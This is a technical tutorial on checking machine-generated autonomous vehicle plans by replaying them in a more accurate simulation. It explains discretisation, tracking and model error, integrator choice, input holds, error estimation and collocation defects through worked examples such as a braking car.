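# Validating machine-generated control plans by simulation before an autonomous vehicle is deployed

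## The plan, the model and the real vehicle

Engineers validate an autonomous vehicle's plan by simulation before the vehicle carries it out. A program called the planner works out the vehicle's commands in advance, such as when to brake, how far to turn the wheels or how hard to run the motors. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner uses a simplified model of the vehicle in which time moves in steps. A second program then runs the same commands through a more accurate simulation, and the engineers compare the two results. They do this because a plan can meet every safety limit in the simplified model and still drive the real vehicle into an obstacle. Engineers use the same check for cars, drones, boats and planetary landers.

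### Equations of motion, plans and safety limits

The state of a vehicle, written x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. A car that also steers needs more: Schweidel, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Safe-by-Design Planner-Tracker Synthesis*, use six numbers, namely two coordinates, the heading, the rate of turn, and the forward and sideways speeds. The input, written u, is whatever the planner controls, such as steering angle and acceleration. The equations of motion connect the two:

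x′ = f(x, u)

Here x′ is the rate at which the state changes, and f is a rule that gives this rate for any state and input. Given the starting state and the input at every later moment, the equations determine the whole motion. Simulation means computing that motion, and the integrator is the numerical method that advances the equations through time.

A plan is a timed sequence of actions or control inputs that the planner computes before execution, together with the states it predicts. The planner checks only the predicted states for safety, but the vehicle receives only the inputs, so the result of the check applies to the vehicle only if the inputs produce those states. A replay tests this by running the finished plan's inputs through a separate, more accurate simulation and comparing the outcome with the prediction.

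A safety limit is a condition that the vehicle's state x must satisfy at every moment, written g(x) ≤ 0. A negative value of g means that the vehicle is within the limit, zero means that it is exactly at the limit, and a positive value means that it has violated the limit. For a car that has travelled s metres towards an obstacle 35 m from its starting point, g = s − 35. Kelly (2017), in *An Introduction to Trajectory Optimization*, calls this a path constraint and gives the example of keeping a walking robot's foot above the ground during a step.

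### Why planners discretise

Any stretch of continuous time contains infinitely many moments. Ramirez, Scala and colleagues (2017) point out in *Numerical Integration and Dynamic Discretization in Heuristic Search Planning over Hybrid Domains* that a planner searching through possible futures would therefore face infinitely many states. An optimiser has a similar problem. It adjusts numbers until it finds the best combination, so a continuous trajectory first has to become a finite set of numbers, as Tedrake (2024) explains in *Underactuated Robotics*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Discretisation solves both problems by replacing continuous time, and sometimes the continuous state as well, with a finite set of values. The time step, Δt, is the interval between successive model updates.

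Discretising only time takes much less computation than discretising the state. A grid over the state grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Tedrake puts the practical limit for grid methods at four or five variables. When only time is discretised, the number of values needed to describe a trajectory grows in proportion to the number of state variables.

The main reason not to take very small steps is computing time. Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* that a finer discretisation usually supports stronger statements about safety but makes each plan take longer to compute. Their two test robots made a new plan every 0.5 s and every 0.375 s while driving, and a planner that misses such a deadline is no use, however accurate it is. A coarse step is therefore often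 reasonable, provided that somebody checks how it affected the result.

### Symbolic plans and optimised trajectories

A symbolic plan, one of the two main kinds of plan, is a list of named actions with times attached, such as starting the heater at 0.9 and taking the picture at 15.02. *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning* (Fox and Long, 2006) sets out PDDL+, the standard language for such planning problems when they include continuous change. PDDL+ has actions, which the planner chooses; processes, which change quantities continuously, such as a heater draining a battery; and events, which are sudden changes that the state triggers, as when the battery reaches its minimum charge. A system that combines continuous motion with such sudden changes is a hybrid system.

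A PDDL+ plan lists only actions, not processes or events, so the plan alone does not show whether the battery will run down halfway through. Fox and Long's motivating cases included Beagle 2, a Mars lander that had to reach nightfall with enough charge to heat itself until morning. They argued that discretisation was the wrong simplification for problems like this, where a good plan runs close to the limits.

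Many planners still discretise time. *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+* (Micheli, Scala and Valentini, 2026) adopts a version of PDDL+ with a fixed clock interval δ, in which every action happens at a multiple of δ. The planner calculates how much each quantity changes between ticks by multiplying its rate of change at the start of the interval by δ. Changes in the rate during the interval have no effect until the next tick. On heavily numeric problems, planners for this discrete version were competitive with the best temporal planners and often outperformed them.

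Ramirez and colleagues use a long planning step, after which the planner may choose a new action, and a shorter simulation step within it to advance the equations. In one of their examples, a boat crosses a region of varying wind with six rudder commands in 2,430 seconds. The planning step could last up to 100 seconds, but the planner cut it short whenever the finer simulation showed a condition changing. Other methods instead validate the finished plan and, if it fails, plan again with a smaller step. For example, in *Plan-based Policies for Efficient Multiple Battery Load Management* (2014), a step of 0.1 gave a faulty battery schedule and a step of 0.01 gave a valid one.

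The other kind of plan is a trajectory from an optimiser: a curve of states and inputs over time that minimises some cost, such as fuel or duration, while obeying the equations of motion and the safety limits. One common way to compute it is collocation, which represents the trajectory by polynomials and enforces the equations of motion only at chosen points. Kelly introduces it with a block that must slide one metre in one second. The unknowns are the block's position, speed and driving force at a handful of times. Between neighbouring times k and k+1, a distance h apart, the optimiser has to satisfy

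position(k+1) − position(k) = ½ · h · (speed(k) + speed(k+1))

and a matching equation for speed and force. The continuous problem has become a finite list of unknowns and equations that standard software can solve. The safety limits go through the same conversion: g(x) ≤ 0 at every moment becomes g(x) ≤ 0 at the chosen points. Nothing in the optimisation stops the curve from crossing the limit in between.

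Tedrake shows that if the equations are linear and the input stays constant during each step, a formula gives the exact state at the next step, so discretisation introduces no error in the motion. For most vehicles the equations are nonlinear and no such formula exists, so the planner has to approximate.

### Discretisation error, model error and tracking error

Discretisation error is the difference between the discretised model's trajectory and the exact solution of the same equations under the same inputs. It is purely mathematical, so engineers can study it without building the vehicle. Simulation engineers use the term "verification" for controlling this error, and Roy's *Verification* defines the term as making sure that numerical results represent the exact solution of a mathematical model accurately enough.

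Model error is the difference between what the equations of motion predict and what the physical vehicle does. For example, the road may be wetter than in the model, the brakes may build up pressure more slowly, or the car may carry four passengers instead of one. Solving the equations more accurately does not reduce model error.

Tracking error is the distance between the planned trajectory and the one the vehicle follows under its feedback controller. A vehicle running open loop executes the planned inputs unchanged. Running closed loop, it measures its position and corrects the inputs as it moves, but some error always remains. *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (2018) gives a simple example in which the planner draws a path with sharp corners and the robot swings wide at each one because it has a minimum turning radius.

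The usual defence against tracking error is a safety margin, the extra distance a plan must keep from a safety limit to absorb unmodelled errors. Schweidel and colleagues computed that their simulated car would stay within 1.44 m of its planned position, so they had the planner treat obstacles of 3 m radius as if their radius were 4.44 m. That margin does not cover discretisation error, which arose because the planner advanced its model in steps of 0.1 s with an approximate rule. They name this as a separate source of error that the margin would also need to include, but they had no bound for it.

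In the work of Schweidel and colleagues and in *FaSTrack* (2021), a framework that surrounds the planned position with a "safety bubble", "tracking error" means the difference between the behavior of the simple model used for planning and that of a detailed model that stands in for the vehicle. It therefore includes the effect of simplifying the equations, but not errors in the detailed model's description of the physical vehicle. Kousik and colleagues bound those errors separately.

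How much of this a replay can reveal depends on what the simulation includes. If the replay runs open loop and solves the planner's own equations much more accurately than the planner did, any disagreement with the plan is discretisation error. If it adds the feedback controller, it can show tracking error as well. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) measured the tracking error of a simulated passenger car this way. A detailed car model in the simulator CarSim followed a planned trajectory at 12 m/s from starting speeds between 10.78 and 13.26 m/s, and the paper used the recorded deviations to set an upper curve for the planner to allow for.

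Model error is hard to detect in simulation. Replaying the plan with more detailed equations exposes errors caused by the planner's simplifications. But if the planner and the simulator both assume dry asphalt, the replay will match the plan even when the real road is icy. Only measurements from the vehicle can reveal that error.

### The running example: a braking car

A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an obstacle 35 m ahead. The plan is to brake at 5 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver, until the car stops. The state consists of the distance travelled, s, and the speed, v. The equations of motion are s′ = v and v′ = −5, and the safety limit is s − 35 ≤ 0.

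The exact stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, so the car hits the obstacle. After 35 m it is still moving at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35), or about 7 m/s (roughly 25 km/h).

Now suppose a planner uses a time step of 1 s and, in each step, must update either speed or position first. If it updates the speed first and then moves the car at the new speed for the whole second, the speeds are 15, 10, 5 and 0 m/s. The planner predicts a stop after 15 + 10 + 5 + 0 = 30 m, with 5 m to spare, and accepts the plan. If it moves the car first, at the old speed, it predicts a stop after 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 m and rejects the plan.

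| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance, speed updated first (m) | Exact distance (m) | Distance, position updated first (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

The speeds are correct in every row. All the error is in the distance, and it has a simple form. Under steady braking the true distance in one step is Δt times the average of the old and new speeds. The speed-first rule uses the new speed alone, so it falls short by half the drop in speed times Δt, which is 2.5 m per step here. Added up over the whole stop, the drops in speed come to the full 20 m/s, and the total error is

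20 · Δt / 2 metres

or 10 m for a step of 1 s. (The formula assumes that the car comes to rest at the end of a step, as it does here.) The position-first rule makes an error of the same size in the other direction. The deceleration has dropped out of the formula, so better brakes would not help: at 10 m/s² the true stopping distance is 20 m, the speed-first planner predicts 10 m, and the error is still 10 m. A smaller step does help, in direct proportion. At 0.5 s the planner predicts exactly 35 m and still just accepts the plan; at 0.4 s it predicts 36 m and rejects it.

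Updating position first is safer for braking, but it rejects some good plans. With the obstacle at 45 m, the car would stop in time, but the planner would predict a stopping distance of 50 m and reject the plan. When the car speeds up, the errors change sign and the position-first rule puts the car behind its true position, so neither order is safe in general.

The 30 m error can arise from a real simulator's default settings. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center, uses a one-second step and the speed-first rule unless the user changes the settings, according to its *Basic Definition* page. With those defaults, the braking formula in *MSCFModel.cpp*, a SUMO source file, gives 30 m for this car with no allowance for reaction time. SUMO also offers a "ballistic" update, which moves each vehicle at the average of its old and new speeds, and for that setting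 the same file gives the exact 40 m. The documentation recommends the ballistic update especially for steps as long as one second. The default may be adequate for studying traffic jams, but it would be worthless as a check on the braking plan, because a replay with the planner's own update rule and step size reproduces the planner's 30 m.

This example has no model error, because the car brakes at exactly 5 m/s², and no tracking error, because it has no feedback controller. Even a controller could not make the plan work, because stopping within 35 m requires braking at about 5.7 m/s² from the start, more than the brakes can deliver.

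### The order of the checks

1. Replay the plan's inputs, from the same starting state, through a separate and more accurate simulation.
2. Estimate the discretisation error in the plan and in the replay itself.
3. Where an estimate is not enough, prove an upper bound, for example by computing the reachable set: all states the vehicle can be in at a given time, given ranges of starting states and disturbances.
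4. Check the safety limits between the time steps as well as at them.
5. Compare the smallest remaining distance to each limit with the safety margin.
6. If the plan fails, refine the discretisation and plan again. For a collocation plan this is mesh refinement: adding, moving or removing time points, or changing the polynomial degree, where the estimated error calls for it.
7. Compare the simulator with measurements from the vehicle. One such comparison can serve many plans, as long as they stay within the conditions that the measurements covered.

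## Replaying a plan correctly

The braking car's equations have an exact solution, which shows the planner's 10 m error directly. The equations for most vehicles have no exact solution, so checking a plan requires a second numerical program. That program can also be wrong, and a careless replay may accept a bad plan or reject a good one.

### The procedure

1. Extract the inputs from the plan with their times, the starting state and every parameter the planner used. Leave the planned states out, because they are what the replay tests.
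2. Rebuild the input between the time points by the same rule as the planner.
3. Choose an integrator that differs from the planner's.
4. Set its error tolerances well below the smallest deviation that matters.
5. Run from the start to the end of the plan without resetting the state to the planned values on the way.
6. Compare the replayed states with the planned ones, and evaluate the safety limits on the replayed states.

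This is the procedure for trajectories. For symbolic plans, a validator program called VAL does the corresponding job.

### Rebuilding the input between time points

A planner returns the inputs as a list of numbers, which doesn't specify the inputs between time points. A zero-order hold keeps each value constant until the next time point, while a first-order hold changes the input linearly from one value to the next.

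The choice of hold can matter as much as the time step. Suppose the car's listed accelerations are 0 at the start and −5 m/s² at 1 s and every later point. With a zero-order hold, the car keeps its initial speed for one second and stops after 60 m. With a first-order hold, the braking builds up during that first second and the car stops after 49.8 m.

For collocation plans the right rule follows from the planner's method. Nie and Kerrigan (2019), in *Efficient and More Accurate Representation of Solution Trajectories in Numerical Optimal Control*, list the matching curves:

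| Planner's method | Input between time points | State between time points |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | constant | straight line |
| Trapezoidal | straight line | quadratic |
| Hermite–Simpson | quadratic | cubic |

Kelly's sliding block uses the trapezoidal rule, so its force should vary linearly between grid points. Other planners let the user choose how the control varies between points. OpenSCvx, an open-source trajectory planner, uses a first-order hold by default and offers a zero-order hold as an option (Hayner, Norris and colleagues, 2026, *OpenSCvx*). Anyone who replays its plans needs to know which setting produced them.

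Many optimal plans switch abruptly between extremes, such as full throttle and full brake. Nie and Kerrigan warn that if a switch falls inside an interval, the matching polynomial through the planned values can oscillate in a way that has no physical meaning. An engineer may smooth out the oscillations or replace them with a constant command, but that changes the plan, so the new version needs its own replay. If the planner assumed straight lines between commands but the vehicle's computer holds each command constant, a replay with the planner's rule tests the planner's arithmetic, and a second replay with the computer's rule is needed to test the commands that the motors will receive.

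### Choosing the integrator and its tolerances

Replaying a plan with the planner's own integrator and time step repeats the planner's errors, as SUMO's default settings do for the braking car. Running the same integrator with a much smaller step reduces the error from the time step, but would not reveal a programming mistake in the integrator. A separate integrator guards against both kinds of error.

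Independence also matters because the integration errors in an optimiser's plan are not random. *Integration Error Regularization in Direct Optimal Control using Embedded RK Methods* (Harzer, De Schutter and Diehl, 2025) gives a small example. The state starts at 1 and obeys x′ = −u·x, with a constant input u between 0 and 30, and the goal is to make x as large as possible after one time unit. Since x(1) = e^(−u), the best choice is u = 0, which keeps x at 1. Using a single step of RK4, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, and starting from a guess of u = 10, the optimiser chose u = 30.

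The formula for one RK4 step explains the result. For this equation the step gives

x(1) = 1 − u + u²/2 − u³/6 + u⁴/24

which is 29,671 at u = 30. The exact value is about 10⁻¹³. A larger u makes the integration error larger, and here the error happens to improve the score, so the optimiser moves towards it. A single step of GL8, a more elaborate Gauss–Legendre method, also led to u = 30. Switching to a better integrator inside the planner is therefore no substitute for checking the result with another one.

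For most vehicle models, a variable-step Runge–Kutta routine such as MATLAB's ode45 is a sensible choice. It estimates the error at each step and shortens the step when the estimate is too large. The main exception is stiff models, which combine very fast and slow motions. *Numerical simulation and direct collocation* (Diehl and Nurkanović, 2023) gives the example x′ = −300(x − cos t), whose solution follows a slow cosine and returns to it very quickly after any disturbance. The explicit Euler method, which uses the rate of change at the start of each step, becomes unstable on this equation unless the step is below 2/300, or about 0.007. The implicit Euler method, which uses the rate at the end of the step, stays stable with much longer steps. A stiff model therefore needs an implicit integrator, such as the Radau method in the Python library SciPy.

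The default error tolerances of ODE solvers are loose. Both ode45 and SciPy's solve_ivp aim for a relative error of about 0.001 in each step, and a per-step tolerance does not limit the total error at the end. The simplest check is to rerun the replay with a tolerance a hundred times smaller. If the end state changes by more than the smallest deviation that matters, the first replay was too inaccurate to judge the plan.

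### What to compare

Comparing only the end point is quick and still catches many faulty plans. Sharma, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Transcription-Induced Failure Modes in 6-DOF Rocket Landing Trajectory Optimization*, planned a rocket landing with fourteen discretisation methods on the same 15 time points. The optimiser reported convergence for all fourteen, which means only that the plans satisfied the discretised equations. They then replayed each plan with ode113, another variable-step MATLAB integrator, and required the landing position to agree within 0.01 in scaled units. Seven plans failed. When they changed the goal from saving fuel to burning as much fuel as possible, which forces more violent manoeuvres, nine failed.

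Their test compares only position at touchdown, so a plan could pass despite an error in the rocket's tilt or a violated limit halfway down. It also cannot show whether a plan is the best one. In the fuel-burning test, the plans from RK4 and a method called Lobatto IIIA both passed the replay, although in each case the optimiser had missed the best known solution. Sharma and colleagues checked for that separately, and only three of the fourteen methods passed both checks.

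A fuller comparison covers every state at every planned time and checks the safety limits on a much finer grid. *State-constrained optimal control with the theory of functional connections* (2026) is a good model for reporting the result. The planner's own curve for one collocation plan barely left the corridor it had to stay inside, but the paper points out that this does not show that the vehicle's equations would produce that curve. Independently integrating the plan's input then gave a largest sampled violation of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ and an endpoint error of 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Both are negligible, and reporting them is much more informative than saying that the plot looked right.

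### A wrong plan that looks finished

Leek and Eriksson (2021), in *Accurate Simulation for Numerical Optimal Control*, built an example in which the planner's integrator hides the main difficulty of the problem. The system has two states and one input:

x₁′ = 0.2·x₁ − 0.26·x₂ + u
x₂′ = x₁

The system's poles, which determine its motion when no control is applied, are 0.1 ± 0.5i. The imaginary part, 0.5, makes the state oscillate, and the positive real part, 0.1, makes the oscillation grow by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.105, per time unit. Over 100 time units, an uncontrolled disturbance grows about 22,000-fold.

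The planner had to bring both states from 1 to 0 in 100 time units while minimising an objective that weighted the square of the input 10,000 times as heavily as the squares of the states. It used implicit Euler with a time step of 1. The optimiser returned a plan in which the states settle smoothly to zero with almost no control, which should have looked suspicious for an unstable system. When Leek and Eriksson replayed the input with ode45, the states diverged.

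The cause takes three lines to derive. For a motion x′ = λx, implicit Euler computes

x(k+1) = x(k) + Δt · λ · x(k+1)

and therefore

x(k+1) = x(k) / (1 − Δt · λ)

With λ = 0.1 + 0.5i and Δt = 1, the denominator is 0.9 − 0.5i, and its size is √(0.81 + 0.25), or about 1.0296. Each step divides the size of the oscillation by 1.0296, when it should multiply it by 1.105. After 100 steps without any control, the planner's model shrinks the state to about a twentieth of its starting size. Little correction was then needed, and because the objective penalised control, the optimiser used hardly any.

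Implicit Euler's damping makes it useful for stiff equations, but here it damps a motion that actually grows. The simulation of the braking car has a milder form of the same error, because the speed-first rule is implicit Euler applied to that car.

A smaller step restores the instability in the planner's model. By the same formula, the model grows once Δt falls below about 0.77, and with a step of 0.1 it grows by a factor of 1.092 per time unit, close to the true 1.105. Leek and Eriksson instead used a more accurate method, fifth-order Legendre collocation. The new plan applies strong control at the start, as expected, and matches a correct replay with ode45.

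### A wrong replay of a sound plan

They then replayed this second, sound plan in another way, with the same integrator and the same default settings, and the states diverged. The only difference was how the program supplied the input. The version that failed is the one most people would write first:

```
function rate(t, x):
    u = planned input at the latest time point up to t
    return f(x, u)

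x_end = integrate(rate, from t[0] to t[N], starting at x0)
```

The planned input is piecewise constant, so it jumps at each time point. A variable-step integrator sets its step sizes automatically, and some steps straddle a jump. Within each step, the integrator evaluates the rate of change at several moments and averages the results. This works when the rate varies smoothly, but across a jump the average gives the old and new inputs the wrong weights.

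Suppose the braking car's brakes come on at 1 s and an RK4 step runs from 0.5 s to 1.5 s. RK4 gives the start of the step a weight of 1/6, the middle 4/6 and the end 1/6. The look-up returns no braking at the start and full braking at the middle and end, so the computed drop in speed is 5/6 × 5, or 4.2 m/s. The true drop is 2.5 m/s, because the brakes are on for only half a second. A variable-step integrator would usually detect an error this large and try a shorter step, but some error within its tolerance would remain.

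In Leek and Eriksson's plot, the input from the faulty replay is almost identical to the planned one. The tiny difference still changes the verdict because the system amplifies it. An error of 0.0001 in the initial state grows to about 2 by the end. Tightening the tolerance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and it slows the replay.

The cure is to stop at every jump and restart:

```
x = x0
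for k = 0 to N-1:
    define rate(t, y) = f(y, u[k])
    x = integrate(rate, from t[k] to t[k+1], starting at x)
    store x
```

Restarting the solver at each time point prevents any step from straddling a jump, so the replay applies exactly the planned input at any tolerance. The published MATLAB code has an error in its first call to ode45, which runs to the end of the plan instead of stopping at the second time point. A first-order hold has corners instead of jumps. These disturb the solver less, and restarting at each time point keeps steps from crossing them too.

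Some simulation environments, such as OpenModelica and Assimulo, let the user declare a jump as an event so that the integrator can handle it. Leek and Eriksson warn that MATLAB and SciPy do not use their event functions to guide the step size, so declaring an event there does not replace the restart.

The mistake is easy to miss because the integrator returns only the states. Saving the input in a global variable during the run does not help, since the integrator also evaluates the rate in trial steps that it later rejects.

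In their second example, they planned a rocket flight to climb as high as possible and varied how strongly the planner penalised sensitivity to air density. For each of twelve settings, they replayed the plan 10,000 times with a randomly varied density parameter. With restarts, the results formed a clear trade-off, and one setting reduced the deviation from the planned flight by about 6% and even gained a little height. With the look-up version, the error made the trade-off curve useless. The error was obvious from the plot, but they note that it might not be in a real project.

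### Open-loop and closed-loop replay

All the replays so far run open loop, which isolates the discretisation error and is the right first test for most plans.

For an unstable vehicle, an open-loop replay can diverge even when the plan is sound, because any difference between the planned and replayed states grows exponentially. Such differences can come from the replay's tolerance or from rounding the inputs when the planner saves them to a file. In the standard example of balancing a pole on a cart, with the masses and length used in *Cart-Pole Optimal Control* (Kaneko and Pacini), a small lean from the upright position doubles about every 0.14 s. The paper's plan lasts only 2 s and reaches the upright position at the end, so an open-loop replay is still practical. If the plan went on to balance the pole for another ten seconds, the errors would double more than seventy times, which is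 too much growth for any ordinary integrator to follow the plan.

A closed-loop replay adds the vehicle's feedback controller:

u = planned input + K · (planned state − simulated state)

The gain K sets how strongly the controller responds to a deviation. In Leek and Eriksson's system, a gain of 0.6 on the first state alone moves the poles to about −0.2 ± 0.47i. Deviations then shrink by a factor of e^(−0.2) per time unit, so small numerical errors no longer matter. Replaying the plan with feedback is also closer to what the vehicle will do, because nobody would deploy an unstable vehicle without it.

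However, feedback can hide a bad plan. If the engineers had replayed the faulty implicit-Euler plan with this controller, the states would still have ended near zero, because the controller would have supplied the control that the plan left out. The replay would have looked successful even though the plan's central prediction, that the system needs almost no control, was false. A vehicle with weak motors might not be able to supply the missing control, and the vehicle in the braking example cannot, because its brakes are already at their limit. A closed-loop replay should therefore enforce the input limits and record the size of the corrections as well as the path.

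An intermediate option is to start each interval from the planned state, integrate to the next time point and compare the result with the plan. Errors cannot build up from one interval to the next, so the test works for unstable vehicles and shows where in the plan the discretisation is poor. However, it cannot replace a full replay. When Sharma and colleagues reset the state after each step in this way, a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method made errors per step comparable to those of a good Gauss–Legendre method. In the full replay, the Runge–Kutta plan still missed the landing point badly because its errors grew much more on the way down.

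For an unstable vehicle, it makes sense to run all three. The interval test checks the planner's arithmetic, the closed-loop run shows the path and the corrections, and the open-loop run shows how long the vehicle could follow the plan if the feedback failed.

### Replay functions in planning software

Dymos, NASA's open-source library for trajectory optimisation, has a built-in replay function. Setting `simulate=True` makes it pass the optimised inputs to SciPy's solve_ivp. Kaneko and Pacini plan with a Gauss–Lobatto method on 40 segments and replay with a different integrator, Radau. They then plot position, angle, their rates and the force from both runs. OpenMDAO's *Modeling Dynamic Systems with Dymos* makes the same comparison for a simpler system, showing the planned states as dots and the replay as a line. In both examples the user has to judge by eye whether the dots lie on the line,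 so a numerical threshold would be wise for routine use.

The plots can still be decisive. In *Multidisciplinary Design Optimization of a Low-Thrust Asteroid Orbit Insertion Using Electric Propulsion*, Medhin, Sial and Servadio (2026) used Dymos to plan a spacecraft's spiral descent from 750 km to 200 km around the asteroid 16-Psyche. With 50 segments, the optimiser converged to a solution in which the spacecraft reached its target orbit, but the replay moved far from the planned points, and the thrust and steering angle oscillated rapidly. They concluded that the grid was too coarse for so many orbits, so they used more than 100 segments and required the steering angle to change smoothly between segments.

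A second plan, for which the optimiser also chose the size of the solar panels, used the same 50 segments but matched its replay much more closely. So the number of segments alone does not show whether a grid is fine enough. Medhin and colleagues compare the flight times of the two plans and attribute a 20% reduction to the larger panels. That figure is doubtful because the slower time comes from the first plan, whose trajectory the replay had shown to be wrong.

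OpenSCvx integrates the state again with the optimised input and compares the final state and objective value with those the solver reported. This gives numbers instead of a plot, but a vehicle can match both and still deviate from the planned path on the way, so the path needs its own comparison.

Users of Moco, which optimises the movements of simulated human bodies, have to arrange the replay themselves, and some have run into problems. *Verification of Moco Predict Study with Integrator*, a forum post by Kindler, describes a lower-back model whose planned movement looked smooth and correct, but whose vertebrae spun around in the forward simulation. In another thread, *Simulate results from MocoSolution*, Lea asked how to replay a walking motion, and a user answered that this works only for simple models. Neither post identifies the cause. A chain of bodies without feedback may well be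 unstable, and an open-loop replay would then fail even for a good plan.

### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The replay differs from the plan at the very first moment | Different starting state, units or parameters | Compare both programs' rates of change for one state and input |
| The gap grows steadily from the start | Discretisation error in the plan | Plan again with half the time step |
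| An unstable vehicle settles with almost no control | The planner's integrator damps a motion that should grow | Run the planner's model with zero input and see whether it grows |
| The inputs oscillate from one time point to the next | Too few time points, or an abrupt switch inside an interval | Add time points there, or limit how fast the input may change |
| An input sits at an extreme value for no physical reason | An integration error that lowers the cost | Replay with an independent integrator and recompute the cost |
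| The gap opens where the input changes | Look-up inside the integrator, or the wrong hold | Restart at each change; plot the applied input over the planned one |
| The replay matches at first, then diverges exponentially, and a tighter tolerance delays the divergence | An unstable vehicle amplifies the replay's own error | Test interval by interval, then run closed loop |
| The closed-loop path matches but the corrections are large | Feedback is making up for a bad plan | Test interval by interval, with the input limits switched on |
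| The replay matches to the last digit | The replay uses the planner's own integrator and time step | Change the integrator |

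## Estimating the discretisation error

A replay shows how much a plan differs from a more accurate simulation. To interpret the difference, an engineer needs to know how much error each calculation contains, usually without an exact solution for comparison. One way to estimate the error is to repeat the calculation with a smaller step. For collocation plans, the engineer can also estimate it from the planned curve.

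### Local error, global error and order

The local error is the error that a single step adds. *Collocation methods for second and higher order systems* (Moreno-Martín, Ros and Celaya) defines it as the difference between the computed state at the end of a step and the exact solution that starts from the computed state at the beginning, so it excludes errors from earlier steps. The global error is the total difference from the exact solution after many steps, and is therefore the one that matters when checking whether the vehicle would hit an obstacle.

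For the braking car with a step of 1 s, the speed-first rule has a local error of 2.5 m and a global error of 10 m after four steps. With a step of 0.5 s, the local error falls to a quarter of that, 0.625 m, because each step lasts half as long and the car loses half as much speed in it. But the stop now takes eight steps, so the global error only halves, to 5 m.

A method has order p if its local error shrinks in proportion to Δt^(p+1) as the step becomes small. The number of steps grows as 1/Δt, so the global error normally shrinks in proportion to Δt^p. The speed-first rule has order 1. RK4 has order 4, so halving its step divides the global error by about 16. The order gives only the rate at which the error shrinks, so a high-order method can still have a large error at a coarse step.

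The global error is not always the sum of the local errors. An early error in the braking car's distance stays the same size until the end, but in Leek and Eriksson's unstable system it would grow exponentially.

### Halving the step

The simplest estimate comes from running the same inputs again with half the step:

| Time step (s) | Predicted stopping distance (m) | Change from the previous run (m) | True error (m) |
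|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | – | 10 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Let D(Δt) be the result with step Δt. If the error is proportional to Δt^p, two runs are enough to remove it:

exact result ≈ D(Δt/2) + [D(Δt/2) − D(Δt)] / (2^p − 1)

This is Richardson extrapolation. For the first two runs, with p = 1, it gives 2 × 35 − 30 = 40 m, the true stopping distance. The 5 m added to the finer run's result is the estimated error of that run. The answer is exact here because the error is exactly proportional to the step. Usually the error is only approximately proportional, and a smaller error remains.

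A third run tests the assumption. The changes of 5 m and 2.5 m have a ratio of 2, as expected for a first-order method. For RK4, the ratio should be close to 16. If the ratio is far from the expected value, the extrapolated result is unreliable.

The inputs have to stay the same in every run. If the planner optimises again at each step size, it may choose different inputs, and the change in the result then includes both the discretisation error and the effect of a different plan.

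### When extrapolation misleads

Extrapolation fails when the steps are too coarse for the error to follow the expected pattern. Leek and Eriksson's system is again an example. Over the whole plan, an uncontrolled disturbance grows by a factor of about 22,000. Implicit Euler gives a factor of 0.05 with a step of 1, 35 with a step of 0.5 and 960 with a step of 0.25. Extrapolating from the first two results gives about 70, which is far too low. The third run reveals the failure, because the change between successive results grows from about 35 to more than 900 when it should halve.

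*Pontryagin-Based Solver with Smoothed Hamiltonian, Adaptive Δt, and PA-Bundle Refinement* (2026) recommends a similar test for planners that refine their own time grid. Whenever the planner splits an interval, it computes the ratio between the estimated error densities before and after the split. A ratio outside the assumed range means the starting grid was too coarse or the range was too narrow.

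Inputs that switch between time points also upset the pattern. Suppose the car's brakes come on at 0.6 s, so that it stops after 52 m, and the planner reads the brake command only at the start of each step. With steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 s, the speed-first rule predicts 50, 55 and 52.5 m. Extrapolating the first two gives 60 m. For the three step sizes, the brakes in the model come on 0.4, 0.4 and 0.15 s late, depending on where the switch falls between time points. Placing a time point at the switch removes this error.

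When a result depends on an event such as a collision, its estimated error can be zero even though the result is wrong. Suppose we want the speed at which the original car, which brakes at once, hits an obstacle at 35 m. With a step of 1 s the simulated car stops short of the obstacle, and with a step of 0.5 s it stops exactly at the obstacle. Both runs give an impact speed of 0 m/s, so the estimated error is zero. With a step of 0.25 s the car hits the obstacle at 5 m/s, and the exact speed is about 7 m/s. It is safer to estimate the error in the stopping distance first. In the 0.5 s run, the car stops 0 m from the obstacle with an estimated error of 5 m, so we cannot tell from that run whether a collision happens.

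### Defects between collocation points

For a collocation plan, an engineer can estimate the error without a second run. The optimiser enforces the equations of motion only at the collocation points, so the planned curve can violate them elsewhere. The size of the violation is the defect:

ε(t) = x′(t) − f(x(t), u(t))

The defect is zero at each collocation point and generally nonzero between them. Kelly integrates its absolute value over each segment:

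η = ∫ |ε(t)| dt

This gives one number per segment for each state variable, in that variable's units, so a defect in position becomes a distance in metres. The calculation must use the curves that match the planner's method, because a different curve through the same points has different defects.

In Kelly's sliding-block example, the best force on a 1 kg block falls steadily from 6 N to −6 N and moves it exactly one metre in one second. Applying the trapezoidal formulas to that force with four segments of 0.25 s gives the correct speeds at the five time points (0, 1.125, 1.5, 1.125 and 0 m/s), but a distance of only 0.9375 m. Between those points, the slope of the position curve changes linearly while the speed curve bulges above it, with a gap of 0.094 m/s in the middle of each segment. The integrated defect is 0.0156 m per segment, or 0.0625 m in total, which is exactly the missing distance.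 A real optimiser would use slightly more force to bring its calculated distance to 1 m, and the block would then overshoot.

The agreement is exact because every defect has the same sign and nothing amplifies it later. In general, the integrated defect estimates how much error each segment introduces, but proving a bound on the final error takes more work.

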